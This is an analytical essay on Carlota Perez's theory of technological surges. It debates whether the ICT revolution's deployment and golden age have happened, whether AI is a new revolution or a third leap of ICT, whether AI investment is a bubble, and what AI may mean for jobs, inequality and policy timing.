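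The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt (2026) brings the two explanations closer together in *Has Populism Won the Culture War*. He argues that populist appeals succeed in times of uncertainty or sudden loss, when many people fear for their economic, political or sociocultural position. On this view, someone who keeps a good income but loses social standing could count among Perez's impoverished. Her phrase would then still hold, but technology would be only one of several things that can impoverish people.

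Her evidence on inequality comes from American tax data compiled by the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez. In her 2012 chart, the top tenth of taxpayers received nearly half of all income before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, and about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. In a later post in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, she makes the same argument using the top 1 percent, whose share approached 25 percent in both booms. Piketty and Saez see the more equal post-war decades as an exception to a long trend, while Perez sees them as the second half of a cycle, which governments completed through policy. The data cover less than two surges in one country, so they can't show which view is right.

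Economists also disagree about how much the top share has risen since then. Gerald Auten and David Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, adjusted the tax data for missing income and changes in tax law and society. They found that top shares had risen less since 1980 than other studies of tax data suggest, and that top shares after taxes and government transfers had changed little since 1960. Piketty, Saez and their colleague Gabriel Zucman reject these results. Much of the dispute is about who receives the income that people hide from tax authorities.

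If Auten and Splinter are right, American taxes and benefits have offset most of the polarisation, so the second peak in Perez's chart largely disappears and she loses her best statistical evidence for a cycle. The impoverished voters she describes could still have a grievance, because benefits don't replace a lost career and national averages don't show what happened in individual steel towns.

### Has the deployment period already happened?

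Curry thinks Perez's model has worked and that she is misreading it. After the dot-com crash, companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook grew by selling to real customers, as production capital does in the model. Regulators later took an interest in the harm the technology did, just as they took up seat belts and drink-driving late in the car surge. Curry therefore thinks the ICT surge is near its end and expects another in the late 2020s, perhaps in biology or materials. Ben Thompson of Stratechery also thinks deployment is largely over.

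Curry explains the missing golden age by arguing that deployment periods often don't have one. When cotton mills and canals spread across Britain after 1797, employers held wages down and unrest was constant. Parliament did not reform itself until 1832. The steel surge's deployment, which he dates from 1893 to 1908, was a time of extreme wealth inequality and violent industrial conflict, and the Liberal welfare reforms began only in 1906. The post-war boom differed because of its political settlement and because its leading industries employed many people and earned decent margins. He suggests that ICT has also created plenty of wealth, but that its owners haven't shared it with workers. A fairer settlement may still come, though possibly late.

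Some of Curry's history is imprecise. He counts the Chartists among the pressures behind the 1832 Reform Act, although their movement began several years later. He also leaves out the Victorian boom, Perez's best example from before 1945. She quotes a letter from the late 1850s in which Friedrich Engels, who had once documented the misery of English workers, warned Karl Marx that prosperity was making the masses "damned lethargic".

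Perez's answer is weaker for the steel surge. She cites the Progressive Era in America, Otto von Bismarck's welfare measures in Germany and David Lloyd George's "People's Budget" in Britain, which she dates to 1906. Bismarck acted in the 1880s, before the crash, so his reforms came too early to be a response to the turning point. Lloyd George introduced his budget in 1909, a year after the Model T had begun the next surge, which was too late to have started the golden age. Perez also told the 2017 roundtable that poverty was rife in the Belle Époque. If that period was golden because it lifted a layer of skilled workers, it is hard to deny that the decades in which China brought hundreds of millions of people out of poverty were golden too.

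Perez's better reply is that deployment should be judged by what happens in the rest of the economy, whereas Curry judges it by how many people use the technology and how well its companies sell. In 2017 she complained that new projects outside the technology sector could not get credit and that governments and schools still ran as bureaucratic pyramids. By this standard, billions of people can be online while deployment has hardly begun. But she has never said how much reorganisation would be enough, so it is difficult to tell a late deployment from one that has gone badly.

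Perez's model allows for the second possibility, since she said in 2012 that the future might be gilded. Accepting it would bring her close to Curry's view. It would also mean that the ICT golden age has been lost rather than delayed, and that her proposals would have to wait for the next technological revolution.

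## 2021 to 2026: where AI falls in the sequence

In her March 2024 essay on AI's place in history, Perez accepts that AI is a revolutionary technology but argues that it belongs to the ICT revolution rather than being a technological revolution of its own. If AI is instead the next revolution, the wait for it may already be over.

### Plastics, electricity and steel

Perez defines a technological revolution as a constellation of innovations that strengthen one another. It usually includes a cheap input for every industry, new products and processes, and a new infrastructure. No single technology, however powerful, can provide all of these. AI will create some industries and eliminate others, but it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. She therefore puts all three in one family of technologies that mechanise mental work.

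Perez sees the ICT revolution as advancing in leaps. Microprocessors, computers and software came first, and the internet and globalisation followed in the 1990s. In 2024 she wrote that AI "may plausibly" become a third leap, together with robotics and networked devices. By December 2026 she was surer, writing on her website's *Research Project* page that a third wave had begun with AI.

Perez mainly compares AI with plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the mass production surge, chemical companies began making polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber on an industrial scale. Like AI, these materials had almost unlimited uses. Manufacturers adopted them in everything from textiles to construction, many workers' skills lost their value, and several countries lost their livelihood from exporting natural materials. Yet plastics were still part of the age of oil and cars. In her lecture *The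 world is at a crossroads*, Perez (2025) lists each surge's innovations in order and puts AI where plastics were in the previous one, with "much more still to come" after it.

Electricity is her second example. From the 1890s it transformed factories and cities, but electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel, so she counts it as a branch of the steel surge.

Her third example, Bessemer steel, fits her argument less well. It arrived in the 1860s, midway through the railway surge, and made engines faster and more powerful, but Perez acknowledges that by 1875 it was the core of the next revolution. A new technology can blend into the current revolution, as plastics did, or be a forerunner of the next, as steel was and as computers were in the 1950s. She thinks AI will certainly blend into the current revolution and could also prepare the way for a sixth, in biotechnology,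 nanotechnology or new materials.

AI's reliance on chips and the internet can't settle whether it is a revolution of its own. Steelmakers relied on coal, iron and railways before steel had its revolution. The answer depends on whether AI brings a new constellation of technologies with it.

### Three marks of a revolution

Perez told Lebdioui that three features make a set of technologies a revolution. It raises productivity and cuts costs across the economy. The knowledge and skills behind its parts reinforce each other. And it provides a new infrastructure that enlarges markets and makes them easier to reach. She was explaining why green technology doesn't qualify, but AI can be checked for the same features.

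AI has so far shown more promise than results on productivity. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that AI has spread faster than any innovation since the Industrial Revolution. But he thinks the productivity gains could take decades to appear, according to the Chinese summary in Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This doesn't rule out a new revolution, because computers also took decades to show up in growth figures.

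AI easily passes the second test, but in a way that supports Perez. Chip designers, network engineers and programmers all contribute to AI, and AI now helps them with their own work. Perez lists AI, microelectronics, software and the internet as fields in which expertise carries over.

The case for a new revolution is weakest on infrastructure. Canals, railways and the internet each gave sellers a way to reach new customers, but AI companies reached theirs through phones and browsers that people already had. Data centres are an enormous construction project, but customers use them over the internet. Electricity supply is a better candidate for new infrastructure. In Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published in November 2025, Ben Thompson hoped that demand from AI would lead to so much new generating capacity that power became almost free, which could make many other inventions possible.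 If that happened, it would be new infrastructure in Perez's sense.

By these criteria, AI looks more like a third leap than a sixth revolution. But the criteria are better at distinguishing a revolution from a loose collection of technologies than at showing where one revolution ends and the next begins. For example, early internet users connected over telephone lines, yet Perez doesn't count the internet as part of the telephone's revolution.

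### The case that ICT is nearly finished

Thompson and the French investor Nicolas Colin agree with Perez that ICT began in 1971, but they think she has missed its deployment.

Thompson made this case on Stratechery in 2021, pointing out that some of the best returns of the previous fifteen years had come from established companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which are production capital in Perez's terms. Venture capitalists had made founding software companies routine. New products saturated their markets within a few years, and companies accumulated profits with no obvious place to invest them. These conditions resemble Perez's description of maturity.

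Thompson also had an explanation for the missing golden age. Perez wrote in 2002 that Nazi Germany's war economy could count as a synergy phase "of a sort", so governments can align themselves with a technology without making life better. Thompson saw this alignment in China's mass surveillance and, in a weaker form, in the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. "Synergies are not always golden," he wrote. The reply is strong because it uses her own example, but it separates deployment from shared prosperity, the part of the theory she cares about most.

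In 2021 Thompson suggested that cryptocurrency could be the next revolution, because it was built on scarcity and decentralisation while the internet had produced abundance and a few giant companies. He admitted he might be wrong. Five years later, investors are putting trillions into AI.

Colin, a former French treasury official who co-founded a start-up accelerator, applies Perez's model to AI and has discussed the model with her. In December 2025 he told Kofinas, host of the podcast Hidden Forces, that ICT is in its maturity phase, chiefly because its dominant companies are now obvious to everyone. Investors crowd into seven technology stocks as they crowded into the "Nifty Fifty" industrial companies around 1970. Andrew Curry quotes more of Colin's evidence in Just Two Things' *10 July 2025. AI* (2025): start-up funding collapsed in 2022, and the AI breakthrough came from OpenAI, using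 Microsoft's computing power. Colin compares AI with lean production, which made mass production more efficient in the 1970s without replacing it.

Two of his arguments are unconvincing. The first is that ChatGPT can't have been a radical innovation because people understood it at once and rival companies soon had similar models. The second is that the decisive moment of a surge is normally clear only in hindsight, whereas AI's was obvious at the time. But entrepreneurs have to recognise a big bang for it to start a surge, and the *Rocket* won its trials in front of thousands of spectators.

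Colin's point about who funds AI is better. J.P. Morgan would not invest in Ford, but the richest companies of the ICT revolution invested in AI immediately, which suggests it suits their business. That counts against AI being a new revolution, but it doesn't show that ICT's deployment is over. Colin thinks digital technology has reached most of the sectors where it can work, and names healthcare, education, construction and government services as what remains. These are very large parts of a rich economy, so Perez could cite the same list to show how much deployment is left.

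### The case for a new revolution

Others count AI as a sixth wave. *AI and the Economy* (2026) places it after mechanisation, electrification, automation and digitalisation, arguing that it transforms cognition. Perez, however, thinks computers have been mechanising mental work since the 1970s.

Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) make the most careful case in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* They work in the same school of economics as Perez and accept that AI grew out of ICT, but they ask whether it has begun to separate from it. In their theory, established firms dominate innovation while a paradigm is settled, and newcomers displace them when a new one appears. A new paradigm should also spread into many industries and make further inventions possible.

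To look for these signs, they searched patent titles and abstracts worldwide for AI keywords and found 23,915 organisations that had applied for AI patents between 2000 and 2016. Over those years, AI patenting accelerated and moved from the core ICT industries towards services outside them. It also became less concentrated, with young and small applicants driving the change, and AI patents led to further innovations. These patterns fit the early phase of a new paradigm.

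But Damioli and colleagues' data stop six years before ChatGPT and under-represent American applicants. The sign that best distinguishes a new paradigm is that small firms displace large ones, and this may have reversed because few organisations can afford the computing power that the most capable models now need. Damioli and colleagues also warn that AI's need for capital could concentrate markets further. Their other argument, that AI predicts whereas computers calculate and the internet manages information, has held up better, and they think generative AI has made this difference plainer.

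### What governments should do under each dating

If AI is a new revolution, Perez's model implies that governments should stand back for now. If it is part of an ICT revolution stuck at its turning point, they should begin the reforms she has urged since 2009. If ICT is already mature, her lecture slides suggest that governments should prioritize funding frontier science to prepare the next revolution. Colin would also rebuild the financial system, which he thinks technological revolutions always transform last.

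The technology journalist John Battelle sides with Perez in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025). He observes that saying a new age has begun helps technology leaders argue for deregulation. He is probably right about their motives, but their claim could still be true.

The policies also overlap more than the debate suggests. Perez told Lebdioui that even at the start of a revolution the state must protect people whose jobs, skills and regions are in decline. By her theory, then, uncertainty about where AI falls in the sequence is no reason to delay welfare reform. The dating matters most for finance, where governments have to decide whether a speculative boom is still funding useful experiments.

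### A third boom and the next crash

In August 2025, Perez told a *Financial Times* columnist, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," in an article that The Irish Times republished. She added that a burst AI bubble could set off larger upheavals, because investors were favouring speculative games such as cryptocurrencies and global debt was more than three times GDP. She called this debt a possible "trigger for gigantic instability".

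The first remark is less informative than it sounds because, by her count, this surge has already had two crashes and neither led to a golden age. Her warning about debt has better support, since crashes have historically done more damage when credit had been growing fast.

Most of the evidence suggests that the AI boom is a technology bubble, in which expected profits attract investors, rather than a credit bubble, in which investors with cheap money look for something to buy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The sum covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. In the 2000s, by contrast, much of the borrowed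 money went into houses that already existed.

Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, looked at some 200 booms that needed physical construction and found that three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. Companies in those busts had built ahead of demand, which AI companies so far have not done. Revenue from AI infrastructure covers an estimated 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover those planned for the next two years, revenue has to grow by 64 percent a year, reaching about 2.7 times its current level by the end of that period.

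Credit is becoming more important, however. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank found AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Sharma says technology giants invest in AI companies, which use the money to buy the giants' services. Some of the revenue in Warren and Gildea's estimate may therefore be the investors' own money coming back. Sharma also thinks interest rates are far below what historical rules would imply, and that a rise in long-term rates could burst the bubble. A report from Queen's University in Canada attributes the boom to surplus capital that can't find profitable uses elsewhere.

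By Perez's main criterion, the share of money going into the new technology, AI investment still counts as a technology boom, though it relies increasingly on credit. This fits awkwardly with her model, which puts the great technology bubble in the installation period, because ICT already had its bubble in the 1990s. Her account of plastics in the 1930s includes no comparable bubble. One would expect a second technology boom on this scale if a new installation period had begun.

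However, the ICT giants are now making some of the largest long-term investments in history, and in 2009 Perez was waiting for them to take the lead from the financiers. This spending looks like the shift to production capital she wanted, except that so much of the money goes back into ICT instead of the industries she hoped it would modernise.

If the boom ends in a crash, it may leave less behind than the railway mania did. Thompson pointed out that telecom companies went bankrupt after 2000 but their fibre cables carried the internet for decades, whereas cloud companies write off AI chips over about five years. Power plants and chip factories last much longer than the chips. In November 2025 he had no doubt that AI was a bubble, because OpenAI had made deals worth $1.4 trillion on reported revenue of $13 billion. By March 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he had changed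 his mind and argued that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, use so much computing power that the spending reflects real demand.

### Jobs and inequality if nothing changes

Perez notes that each stage of ICT has destroyed some jobs and created others, but she doesn't forecast how many AI will destroy. On her website, she mentions jobless growth as something many people fear. She rejects the idea that a technology determines the outcome. She told Lebdioui that society will accept only some of what is technologically feasible, and that even less is profitable, so governments can influence which options companies choose.

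Perez worries about what companies will choose under present rules. If financial markets stay unregulated and cut off from the real economy, she expects AI to add to income polarisation, and with it to autocratic populism and wasted innovation. In the 2024 essay she imagines an ever more unequal economy in which many people while away their time in the metaverse as the climate deteriorates. Damioli and colleagues cite research that gives some support to the worry about inequality. It found that between 1980 and 2016 the growing market power of large American companies outweighed the benefits of higher productivity from technology.

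The postwar precedent behind her optimism is weaker in the case of AI. After 1945, new demand for houses and cars helped to maintain wartime full employment because factories and building sites needed workers. A green boom would create jobs in the same way only if people remained cheaper or better than AI at the new work. They seem likely to keep that advantage for a while in insulating homes and repairing refrigerators, which Perez recommends, but much less likely to keep it in office work, where AI is most capable. If they lose it, governments might have to share the gains mainly through taxes and benefits, with wages spreading less of them than they did after the war.

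### Whether AI can speed up the clock

All these dates assume that a technology takes decades to spread. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They see a chance of between 35 and 65 percent that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one leading laboratory.

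Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect rapid progress and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think AI will still affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. Perez reasons similarly that firms are slow to change and governments slower still. If this slowness is still the bottleneck, faster research will improve the models but won't bring the golden age much closer.

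But the bottleneck is largely the time people take to learn, and AI as capable as the AI Futures Project describes would not need to wait for them. A new company could staff itself with AI that already knew the best methods and take customers from firms still retraining their managers. Diffusion through competition could then take years instead of decades. Power stations would still take time to build, and voters and legislatures would move no faster than before.

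The gap between technology and institutions, which Perez regards as the cause of the turning point, would then widen. In earlier surges, workers lost their jobs and skills over twenty or thirty years, and governments still responded late. If the same losses came within five years, her case for building institutions now would be stronger, but her dates would be a poor guide to how long governments had. A sixth revolution, in biotechnology or materials, could also begin before ICT had its golden age.
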